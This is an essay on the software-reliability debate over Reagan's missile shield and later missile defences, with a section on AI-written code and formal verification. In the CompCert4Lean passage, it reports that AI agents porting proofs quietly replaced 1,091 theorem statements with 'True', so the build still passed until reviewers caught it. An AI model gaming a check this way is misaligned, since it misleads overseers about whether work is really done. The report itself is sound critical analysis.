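Three hundred tests is not a large number for a simulator. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that simulated attacks would be realistic tests because a computer cannot distinguish them from real ones and must respond to both in the same way. That is true, but the doubt was whether the simulated attacks would resemble a real one. Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would be particularly hard for SDI, because the effects of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are complex and the enemy's countermeasures were a matter of speculation.

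### One shared fault and three layers

The same difficulty affects the arithmetic of layered defence. Take three layers that each stop 80 per cent of the warheads reaching them. If they are independent, the share that gets through all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 80 warheads out of 10,000. Now add a 10 per cent chance that one shared fault, such as a wrong assumption about decoys that all the layers rely on, disables the entire defence:

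0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,072

The expected number of warheads landing is now 1,072, more than thirteen times as high as before. This is an average of two possible outcomes, a 90% chance that 80 warheads land and a 10% chance that all 10,000 do.

Extra layers would hardly help. An equally good fourth layer would cut ordinary leakage from 80 warheads to 16, but the expected total would fall only to about 1,014. Keeping three layers and halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce the total to 576. In this example, shared faults let through more warheads on average than ordinary leakage does once their probability exceeds about 0.8 per cent.

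The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, and nobody had a measured one. To show that the probability of a shared fault was below even 1 per cent, SDIO would have needed about 300 realistic tests of all the layers working together, with no failures. Both sides agreed that SDIO could not run a single such test at full scale.

### The telephone network

Since nobody could measure the shield directly, both sides compared it with other large systems. The defenders' favourite example was AT&T's telephone switching software, which McCarthy said had worked when AT&T turned it on. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president of AT&T Bell Laboratories and a former chairman of the Defense Science Board, told a Senate hearing that similar systems on the ground had already demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential attributes of SDI's battle management. He considered the public telephone network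 the most applicable example.

People who designed and maintained the switches gave Congress a different account. In a letter quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, they wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, despite rigorous tests. New software arrived with about one error per thousand lines, and extensive testing and simulation could not find every error. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would enter service with about 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could identify the harmless ones in advance.

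The telephone network became dependable through use. Millions of people used it every day, engineers could measure the traffic, and if a new switch worked badly they could put the old one back while they repaired it. Callers who lost a connection dialled again. AT&T also had about a century of experience, in which each new system differed only slightly from the one before. Some people tried to cheat the network, but they wanted to use it and had little interest in destroying it.

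The Office of Technology Assessment set SDI beside the telephone network and Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s, and asked which features of dependable systems each one had:

| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long everyday use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Working conditions known in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
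| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplicity of design | Yes | Uncertain | Not yet known |
| Tight control of development | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

Even a system with a yes in every row of the table could fail. In December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of its long-distance switching systems. The software had run for about a month when, on 15 January 1990, a piece of equipment connected to the New York switch developed a fault and the switch began a routine reset. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, said such a reset took four to six seconds (relayed in Neumann, 1990, *Cause of AT&T network failure*).

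The failure began when the switch came back into service. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, an account of the collapse, closely spaced messages could overwrite data in a neighbouring switch. The neighbour detected this, handed over to its backup and reset itself, but a second pair of messages then shut down the backup. When that switch recovered, it sent out its backlog of calls in the same closely spaced pattern and brought down other switches. The cause was a one-line error in the recovery software, which AT&T had tested rigorously. Stabilising the network took nine hours, and more than 50 million calls failed. The *Los Angeles Times* (1991) put the loss of capacity at half.

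The breakdown came several years after the debate, but it shows how a common-mode failure works. Each of the 114 switches could run without the others, but all of them had the same error in the code that was supposed to protect them, and a month of real traffic had not revealed it. McCarthy's supporters could fairly reply that the network had an excellent overall record and was working again the same day. But the outage lasted nine hours, about eighteen times the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so a missile shield would not have had time to recover.

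### Systems that cannot have a full rehearsal

A better counterexample came from Martin Moore, who wrote most of the central software for Cape Canaveral's range-safety system, which sends the command to destroy a missile that veers towards a populated area. In a message that Neumann circulated in August 1985, Moore explained that nobody could test the system fully in the sense Parnas's supporters demanded, because that would mean blowing up a missile just to test it. Failing to send the command could kill thousands of people, and sending it by mistake could destroy a space shuttle. Moore still judged the risk acceptably low.

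Moore's example shows that software can be useful without a complete live test, but it is less helpful for judging a system that must face an enemy. The range-safety engineers know which rocket is on the pad, where it should go and what their own radio signals look like, and no opponent is trying to deceive them. They can therefore test most of the system's parts separately and have good reason to expect the parts to meet familiar conditions on launch day.

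Cohen's comparison with the Space Shuttle is closer in complexity. John Garman, a NASA software manager, described what happened before the first orbital launch in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). Four of the shuttle's computers ran identical programs and checked one another, which protected against a broken computer but not against an error in the program. NASA therefore gave a fifth computer a backup program written by a different company. The backup monitored the data passing to and from the other four so that it could take over at any moment.

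On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew and technicians could not get the backup to synchronise with the main computers. They had to postpone the flight. Everyone first suspected the backup, but the error was in the main program and had a long history:

1. When the first computer came on, it had to calculate a starting time for its regular cycle of tasks. It took the current time from a queue of scheduled events, or from its own clock if the queue was empty.
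2. About two years before the flight, programmers added a shared routine that happened to leave an entry in the queue. The entry was close enough to the current time to do no harm.
3. A year later they lengthened a delay in this routine to cure an unrelated problem. The entry now lay further in the future, so the computer could conclude that its chosen starting time had already passed.
4. When this happened, the operating system moved almost all its tasks back by one cycle. A few tasks stayed on the original schedule and seemed to the backup to be a cycle early. It treated their data as noise and stopped listening.

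The error occurred only if the computer was switched on at an unlucky moment, a 1 in 67 chance. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 200 starts from scratch for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Most simulations did not start from scratch because that took too long, and those that did also needed an accurate model of the telemetry system to reveal the error. According to Garman, one laboratory apparently hit the problem about four months before the flight. Understandably, nobody pursued it, since a repeat of the test would almost certainly have gone well.

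The episode supports both sides. Thousands of hours of testing had missed a fault that came from two sensible changes, and the fault appeared through a backup that NASA had added for safety. Garman reported that people on the project still argued over whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable. But the error was not dangerous in flight. NASA restarted the computers, launched two days later, and flew the mission successfully. An enormous new program can therefore work on its first full mission, though NASA had already done years of ground and flight tests and was flying through an atmosphere that engineers understood well.

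### Safeguard

Safeguard was the only one of these systems that had even part of the same job as SDI. Its nuclear-armed interceptors were meant to protect American missile silos. Its builders planned up to twelve sites, but according to *Safeguard System*, a technical description of the programme, arms-control talks and related decisions reduced this to one complex in North Dakota and a command centre in Colorado. The Army declared Safeguard operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, a history based on the Nixon archives, records that dismantling it took only a few months.

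*Safeguard System Evaluation*, an engineering account of the testing, states that engineers judged the system's capability primarily by simulation and used live tests to check the simulators. In the live tests, at Meck Island in the Pacific, they fired interceptors at real intercontinental missiles, usually one or two at a time. The test site could not reproduce the number of objects in a full attack or the nuclear explosions that would black out the radar. It also lacked the long-range radar and the battle-planning software, and each shot was expensive.

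The engineers filled these gaps by running the real software against an artificial attack at a centre in New Jersey and using the data to validate their simulations of battle planning and target selection. They could compare their models of tracking and interception with a missile in flight, but they could compare their simulation of battle planning, the part most like SDI's central problem, only with the software's response to another simulation. This could catch many programming mistakes, but it would have missed an error in what both simulations assumed about nuclear blackout.

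Tests of the prototype did catch one design mistake. The programmers had prepared the software to cope with the wrong faults. They had designed the program to make such changes easy, so they corrected the mistake in only a few weeks, although they had to alter perhaps 10 per cent of the operational code. This is good evidence that testing and modular design are valuable, and that capable people can easily guess wrongly about failures.

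Safeguard shows that programmers could build working software for a limited missile defence. Nobody ever attacked it, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked in war. It also had an easier task than SDI, because it defended a small area late in the missiles' flight and built on a series of earlier air defences. One of these, a Second World War anti-aircraft gun director, eventually reached a 90 per cent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs, but its operators had months of real attacks in which to improve.

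### Lin's analysis and the 1988 studies

Herbert Lin of MIT had been working on the question before Parnas resigned. In February 1985 he circulated a draft titled "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" (BMD is ballistic missile defence). The final version, Lin (1985), *Software for ballistic missile defense*, replaced it later that year. In December he published *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) for general readers in *Scientific American*. Its summary concludes that developing reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible", which is more guarded than most of Parnas's statements to the newspapers. His objection to Moore's first calculation applies equally to the layer arithmetic.

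The Office of Technology Assessment published the most thorough public assessment in May 1988, after Congress asked it whether SDI could meet its software requirements. The Office's advisory panel included Parnas, Seitz, Shore and a former chief scientist of SDIO, though the members did not have to endorse the result.

The agency defined its terms more carefully than most people in the debate. It counted a fall to 10 per cent or less of expected performance as a catastrophic failure, so a shield designed to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. It admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. It judged that there was a "significant probability" of such a failure in the system's first use in a real war, and explained that this meant a probability large enough to take seriously.

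The agency gave no number, and could not have calculated one from the evidence available. Its judgement rested on experience with other large systems, none of which had faced the same combination of new technology, changing requirements and an enemy. It thought that questions about the software's dependability might never have a good technical answer, and that foreseeable improvements in software engineering would do little to change this, but it did not say that the software was certain to fail.

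The study also suggested that the software might never pass its peacetime tests, a possibility Parnas had said little about. Programmers introduce new faults as they correct old ones, and in an old or much-altered program they may add errors faster than they remove them. If Soviet countermeasures kept forcing changes, SDIO might never have a version that went unchanged long enough for anyone to trust it.

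Some software developers took a middle position. They were willing to try, provided SDIO fixed the requirements first, built in stages on earlier missile defences, tested each stage realistically and was prepared to abandon the project if it could not show that the result was trustworthy. This seems a sensible way to learn what is possible. But, as the developers recognised, it requires a government to keep its alternatives open after spending a very large sum.

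SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that it could test adequately. It pointed out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without complete system tests. But by 1988 neither had been through the kind of war it was designed for, so these examples showed only that governments were willing to rely on such systems.

Much of the argument was therefore about simulation. SDIO planned a National Test Bed, a computer network for testing a defence without building one. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that SDIO had started buying the Test Bed in February 1986 and expected to spend more than $900 million on it by 1993, but that the purchase had not gone as planned. CPSR published its own study of the Test Bed, also in 1988.

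The Office of Technology Assessment worried that simulation was crowding out other work. By June 1987 SDIO had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. About $78 million of this was for simulations and simulation technology, $3.1 million was for fault tolerance, and $2.5 million was for developing new methods of software engineering. Better simulators would certainly have helped to find errors, but a faster computer running the same assumptions was of limited use if the central doubt was whether the simulated war resembled a real one.

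The study partly supported the defenders on deterrence. Soviet planners would find it just as hard to estimate the software's dependability, and an American government might reasonably decide that a shield which passed every peacetime test was good enough to deter an attack. If deterrence worked, the shield would never have to prove itself in battle. But the agency did not accept that this more modest goal solved the software problem. Even if the system was meant only to improve deterrence, the United States could not be highly confident that its performance would decline gradually under a heavier attack rather than collapse.

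### The Patriot at Dhahran

An American missile defence was first used in combat in 1991, during the Gulf War. The Army had designed the Patriot, a mobile system, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and had later adapted it for use against short-range ballistic missiles. In the war it defended bases and cities in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February a Scud struck an Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery responsible for defending the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this to a software error.

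After the Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the software used the object's velocity and the time to predict where it would be on the next radar scan. The system then examined only a small region around that point, called the range gate, and kept tracking the object if it appeared there.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The software had to convert this count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the converted time came out slightly too small. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second for each tick. After 100 hours there had been 3.6 million ticks, and

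3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in that time. The error grew steadily for as long as the battery stayed on:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the target would fall outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong place and the system could not track the Scud.

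Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody at Dhahran knew a restart was necessary. The designers had assumed that a Patriot would move frequently and operate for only a few hours at each location, and under those conditions the error did no harm.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. A shift of 50 per cent would make the system lose its target, and since the shift grew in proportion to time, officials could easily have calculated the limit of 20 hours. GAO found that they did not, because they assumed other users did not run their batteries that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The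 corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Recorders might have revealed the problem sooner. The Israelis attached them to their Patriots, but American commanders refused to because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The fear was reasonable with such complicated software, but the refusal deprived the programmers of the information they needed to improve it.

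Dhahran proves that a defence can pass its tests and then fail in war because its users depart from an assumption that nobody thought to test, though a single case can't establish a failure rate. It also matches Parnas's account of how software becomes reliable, since users found the error in the field and programmers had a correction ready in days. The correction came too late for the soldiers in the barracks, though the war lasted just long enough for it to help afterwards.

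Leaving a Patriot switched on for a day or two in peacetime would have exposed the error, and the Army ran an endurance test afterwards. The case therefore does not prove that adequate testing was impossible. A defender of SDI could attribute the Dhahran failure to an avoidable oversight, and would be right about this particular error. Parnas would presumably reply that the necessary test is usually obvious only once someone knows what went wrong.

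The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* notes that the Patriot hit all six of its targets on the test range before it was used in the Gulf War. George Lewis and Theodore Postol analyzed video recordings from the war and concluded that it missed at least 28 of 29 Scuds, though the Army disputed their findings. The Scuds tended to break up as they came down, which made them spiral unpredictably.

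If Lewis and Postol are even roughly right, bad luck cannot explain the difference between the tests and combat. Six successes in six tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39 per cent, but a system that succeeded only once in 29 attempts would have had about one chance in 600 million of hitting all six targets. The test targets must have been much easier to hit than the real ones. The Iraqis probably did not even intend their missiles to spiral, and an enemy trying to confuse the defence could make interception harder still.

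The Patriot improved with experience. By the Army's count, a newer version stopped all nine missiles heading for places it was defending in the 2003 Iraq war. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Federation of American Scientists attributes these deaths partly to software that did not identify friendly aircraft reliably enough, a problem that rarely arises on a test range with no other air traffic.

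### From SDI to limited defence and Golden Dome

SDI never produced a comparable test of its own software. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected it towards protection against limited strikes, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year. By the time the Pentagon renamed SDIO in 1993, the United States had spent about $30 billion without deploying the shield. Two of the programme's former directors, Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, defended the investment that September in an article on its benefits, included in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The research may well have been worth the money for other reasons, but it did not settle whether anyone could have trusted the complete system, because that system never existed.

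Later American defences had a smaller task. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with interceptors in Alaska and California, is meant to stop a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor and the Army's THAAD system deal mainly with shorter-range missiles. The Federation of American Scientists gives their results up to October 2013:

| System | Successful intercepts | Attempts |
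|---|---|---|
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | 8 | 16 |
| SM-3 | 19 | 23 |
| THAAD | 11 | 11 |

These results disprove the cruder claim that no computer could guide one missile into another, but they are weaker evidence about reliability. With eight successes in 16 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. Even THAAD's perfect score was compatible with a failure rate of up to 24 per cent. The engineers also changed the equipment between tests, and crews knew to within a few hours when to expect a target.

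A limited attack removes some of Parnas's difficulties. The software has few objects to follow, and the defence can fire several interceptors at each one. Most importantly, testers can stage something close to the real event, since simulating a one-missile attack requires only one target missile. If four interceptors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting a warhead, it has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through. Against 10 warheads, the same defence has only about an even chance of stopping them all. Against 10,000, it would need 40,000 interceptors and would still let through about 625 warheads. Even the 6 per cent figure would be meaningless if a decoy fooled all four interceptors, so Parnas's argument keeps some force against a small attack.

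Nuclear warheads also raise the standard a missile defence must meet. During the Second World War, shooting down 10 per cent of attacking bombers could be enough to deter further raids, but a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city.

American policy has since moved back towards Reagan's aim. In an executive order of 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump called for a shield against missiles from both major and smaller powers, with interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the boost phase. The project became known as Golden Dome. That May, Trump put its cost at $175 billion, promised a success rate close to 100 per cent and said it would be operational before his term ended in January 2029. At the end of 2026, little more than two years remain to meet that schedule.

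Golden Dome's planners have far faster computers than SDIO had, and interceptors with real test records, but their software still has to make many separately built systems work as one defence. When the Pentagon first tested Aegis and THAAD together, the interceptors hit their targets but the computers and communications did not work together properly. Engineers can find and repair such faults on a test range, but they cannot rehearse a Russian or Chinese mass attack there. To show even 90 per cent reliability against such an attack, they would need 29 tests that resembled it, all without a failure.

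## Can better methods, proofs or AI remove the obstacle?

Nobody can rehearse a mass missile attack, so confidence in a missile shield's software has to come at least partly from how people write it and what they can prove about it. Parnas did not expect twenty years of research to make the SDI software attainable, and he discounted AI, automatic programming and formal verification. McCarthy wrote in July 1985 that there was time to develop program verification alongside the shield's hardware. Editing notes in the file mark the paragraph containing this forecast for deletion, so he may never have sent it to anyone.

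Both forecasts covered several problems. Programmers had to write a very large program, verify that it met its specification, and know that the specification fitted an enemy whose plans were secret. Progress on these problems has been very uneven.

### Writing the program

Parnas thought "automatic programming" would remain a flattering name for a more convenient programming language. He was right for more than twenty years, but his description is now out of date. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 software professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of their 2025 code. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote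 more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Lines of code are a crude measure, and the amount of work a machine can do without help matters more. AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a much larger project, *OSFoundry* (2026) describes how agents built a complete operating system from a plan and a specification. The system started up and passed its functional tests, but nobody proved it correct. The agents later added a graphical interface when the researchers changed the specification.

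Parnas was wrong on two points about what was possible. He expected software generated from a description that left out the steps to be too slow for strict deadlines, but today's models can choose efficient steps themselves, as a human programmer would. He also said that successes in AI solved particular problems and offered no general technique. Large language models are a general technique, and because they learn from examples, his complaint about the inconsistent rules that experts supply does not apply to them.

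People still have to decide whether to accept the code that AI writes. In a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI agents made programmers more productive but that code review held back much of the gain. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. SDI's planners would have had the same problem on a much larger scale. AI might now write the 24.61 million lines of code in one Air Force estimate fairly quickly, but people would still need a reason to trust that code.

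### Proving that it meets its specification

The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. More than two decades later, two projects went far beyond that.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its C code always follows a formal specification. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Leroy proved in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the translated program behaves as the original does, provided the original contains no undefined operations, such as reading past the end of an array. Both projects used a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct a proof and checks every step.

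The table compares them with xv6, a small teaching kernel that two researchers at MIT verified with AI agents in 2026.

| | seL4 | CompCert | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8,700 lines of C | 42,000 lines including proofs, of which 14 per cent are the compiler | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 32,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 | About 3 person-years | 102 days |
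| Main result | The code follows its specification and never crashes | Translation preserves a program's behaviour | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and certain typed commands produce only permitted output |
| Taken on trust | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware | Definitions of the two languages, parser, assembler, linker, proof assistant | Models of the processor, memory and devices, and the proof checker |

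The proofs found many errors that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and early work on a second version of seL4 had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and verification then found another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, some serious enough to crash the kernel. seL4's developers report no departures from the specification in verified code since 2009, although they have found small defects in every category of code and hardware that they had assumed to be correct. They also cite a group that spent six years of processor time testing CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler the group had tested without finding wrongly translated code.

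Changes took a lot of work to re-verify, which would matter for a missile shield whose enemy keeps changing tactics. One new seL4 feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent 4,257 theorems from Iris, a mathematical toolkit for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. For each theorem, the agent wrote a proof, the proof assistant checked it and returned any error, and the agent tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all of them without an expert's help. Earlier automatic systems had proved about 12 to 48 per cent of theorems that were mostly easier. However, human experts had already written the theorem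 statements, so the agent never had to decide what was worth proving. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes commercial engineers applying similar tools to production cryptographic code.

The xv6 project comes closest to answering Parnas's practical objections, which concerned hardware failures, programs that do several things at once, and long proofs that only their authors would read. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a kernel running on eight processor cores, with interrupts arriving at any moment and power failures at any point. They did not need to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because the proof assistant had checked them. If both men worked on nothing else, the effort came to a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 for seL4.

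The comparison slightly favours xv6. Its proof does not yet show that every process will keep making progress, or that one process's data cannot leak to another. But the seL4 proofs still apply only to a single core (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). A power cut is also mild damage, since the whole machine stops and restarts with its disk intact, whereas a missile shield would have to keep operating in battle with some of its computers destroyed.

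All these programs are tiny beside SDI. Heiser writes that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. Suppose the specification grows in step with the code. At the xv6 rate, 24.61 million lines would take about 2,000 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size, which a large defence programme could afford, but more than 7 million if it grew with the square. Dividing a specification of size n into k separate modules reduces the effort from n² to

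k × (n/k)² = n²/k

though Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original. The Eastport Group's loosely coordinated battle groups would have been much easier to verify than the contractors' centralised designs for the same reason. But the engineers would still have to prove something about the groups acting together. Anjana Rajan, in a keynote abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, warns that every component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

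McCarthy was right that verification would advance a long way, but it did not advance fast enough for SDI. In 1993, when the Pentagon renamed SDIO, the completed kernel proof that Klein and colleagues later cited covered 320 lines of assembly code for a highly idealised design. The twenty years Parnas named ended in 2005, four years before seL4 was verified. His pessimism about proof was therefore correct for that period, but it is badly out of date as a statement about technology now.

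### Fetzer's objection to proofs about machines

In September 1988, the American philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Communications of the ACM* that computer scientists were misdescribing what proofs of program correctness could ever achieve. His article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguished a program as a mathematical object from a program running on a physical machine.

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. It can therefore establish what a program does on an abstract machine, whose rules are true by definition.
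2. A real computer is a physical object, and whether it obeys those rules is a question about the world.
3. People can only answer that question by observation, which never gives complete certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a real computer runs it.

A proof can show that an instruction to add 2 and 2 gives 4 on any machine that adds correctly, but it can't show that a particular chip has no manufacturing fault. Smith had worried about whether the specification matched the world, whereas Fetzer pointed to a gap between the program and the machine that runs it. That gap would remain even if the specification were perfect.

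The article provoked furious letters. Ten computer scientists, among them Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, attacked the journal for publishing it. The main reply was that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody in the field made. Researchers who verify programs state their assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and their proofs hold only under those assumptions. Defenders of verification also pointed out that all applied mathematics works this way. An engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge is useful even though it doesn't prove that the steel will behave as the equations require. Researchers can also reduce the number of assumptions by verifying the layers beneath a program, such as the compiler or the chip's design.

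Fetzer's argument was logically sound, but as his critics said, it barely weakens careful claims. Later work supports both sides. Heiser acknowledges that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or someone physically tampers with it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor, on which their proof depended. But seL4's team has since proved that the machine code matches the C program, so its users no longer have to trust the compiler.

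Fetzer later returned to the subject in *Computer Reliability and Public Policy*, citing an article on nuclear war by CPSR's Alan Borning. For a missile shield, though, chip reliability was the lesser worry. Engineers can run millions of identical chips for years in peacetime and expose some of them to radiation, but they have no such access to the enemy's plans.

### A proof that leaves out the enemy's tactic

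Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares a specification to a contract and warns that the people who write a specification may have said something they didn't mean or failed to think of everything they need. A proof checker cannot detect either mistake.

AI agents recently made this kind of mistake on a large scale. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to move CompCert's proofs from one proof assistant to another. One expert directed the work and finished in about six weeks, giving technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions. But the first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True", which is very easy to prove and establishes nothing about a compiler. The software had still built without errors. Reviewers, also AI agents, caught the mistakes by comparing each statement with the original,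 but someone specifying a missile shield has no original to use for such a check.

A small invented example shows what might go wrong. Suppose an attacker releases 10 warheads and 90 empty balloons above the atmosphere. Intelligence reports say that the heavy warheads cool by about 0.2 degrees a minute and the balloons by about 3. The designers write this specification, where c is the measured rate of cooling:

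Fire at an object if c < 1. Otherwise ignore it.

A programmer implements the rule in one line and proves that the program follows it for every possible value of c. In the expected attack, the program fires only at the 10 warheads. The attacker then puts each warhead inside a balloon, insulated so that the outer skin cools like that of an empty balloon. Every object now cools by 3 degrees a minute. The program still follows the rule, as proved, so it ignores all 100 objects and the 10 warheads land.

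The designers could have the program fire at every object, but that would take 100 interceptors instead of 10, and the attacker could cheaply add more balloons. They could look for another difference, such as how an object wobbles, but the attacker could try to disguise that too.

Some proofs do cover an enemy's actions. Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel would follow its specification whatever user programs did, even if they were malicious. They could prove this because a program can affect the kernel only through a fixed set of requests, and the specification gives the right response to each. In the balloon example, the designers also covered every possible measurement, but a warhead and an empty balloon can produce the same one, so the right response depends on something the measurement doesn't reveal. A proved kernel could make a missile shield much harder to hack, but it would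 not help distinguish warheads from empty balloons.

Better AI could still help with the specification. A model could act as a red team, suggesting thousands of countermeasures and pointing out assumptions the designers had made without noticing. It might well have suggested the insulated balloon. This would make an omission less likely, perhaps much less. But nobody could prove the list complete, and some of what the designers needed to know, such as how a particular Soviet decoy behaved, was secret and could not be worked out by reasoning.

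### Software that learns during the battle

A program might not need a complete specification of the enemy if it could learn during the attack. McCarthy wanted software that could adapt, and he thought adaptability made verification especially important.

The balloon example shows how learning might help. Suppose the program fires 10 interceptors at objects chosen at random to check its assumptions, and every shot hits. There is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the 10 objects contains a warhead. If the sensors can recognise a warhead from the debris, the program can detect that its rule about cooling is wrong and fire at everything that remains. This takes 100 interceptors, but it stops an attack that the defence would otherwise have missed entirely. The designers needed to foresee only that they might be wrong about cooling, not the specific trick with the balloons.

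A sceptic would answer that the designers have only moved the gap in their knowledge. They still had to decide what counts as evidence, in this case the debris, and how quickly the program should revise its conclusions. An attacker who knows or guesses these choices could load some of the empty balloons with scrap metal to produce misleading debris, or send a first wave designed to teach the program a false rule and follow it with the real warheads. Testing also becomes harder, because by the end of the battle the program is no longer the one the engineers tested. They could still prove fixed limits on what it may learn, for instance that it will never fire at a friendly satellite, but proving that it will learn the right lesson would require describing everything an attacker might teach it.

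Learning eases the problem when the enemy repeats a tactic and the software gets quick feedback on its decisions. The anti-aircraft gunners who faced months of V-1 attacks had both advantages. A shield facing one massive launch would have less of both. The missiles' midcourse phase lasts about 25 minutes, and if the software mistakes a warhead for a decoy balloon, the clearest evidence of the error is the warhead's explosion.

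## Speed, false alarms and the removal of human decisions

CPSR's members worried about the speed of nuclear war before anyone had proposed SDI. Both superpowers already used computers to watch for missiles, and a false alarm might leave leaders only minutes to find the mistake before deciding whether to fire back. A missile shield would shorten the time further. CPSR's 1987 packet for its public speakers, quoted by Finn and DuPont, described SDI as "an armed early warning system".

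*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) was the fullest treatment of the subject. Borning had presented parts of it to an international congress of physicians against nuclear war, and *Computers and People* published a version in early 1985. The final article appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1987. Borning also turned it into a chapter of *Breakthrough*, a book by Soviet and Western scholars.

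### The minutes available

American satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, and computers turned the data into a warning within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect an intercontinental missile roughly halfway through its half-hour flight, so commanders could check the satellite warning against a different kind of sensor.

These times mattered most for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. A country that waits for the explosions can be certain the attack is real, but it may lose its land-based missiles. This danger grew as missiles became more accurate. Half the warheads from the Soviet SS-11 would land within about 1,400 metres of their targets, and a newer Soviet missile had cut that distance to 350 metres, which put even concrete silos at risk. If the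 United States launched its missiles before the Soviet warheads landed, the warheads would hit empty silos.

Commanders who waited for the radars would have about 15 minutes left to confer, reach the president, get a decision and launch the missiles. An attack from closer range would leave less time. The Soviet Union would have at most 12 minutes after the launch of a Pershing II, an American missile based in Western Europe. Soviet officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response, but the Soviet defence minister denied in March 1983 that the country was doing so.

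American policy was deliberately vague about launch on warning. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy could never rule it out. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that declared policy was a poor guide and that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

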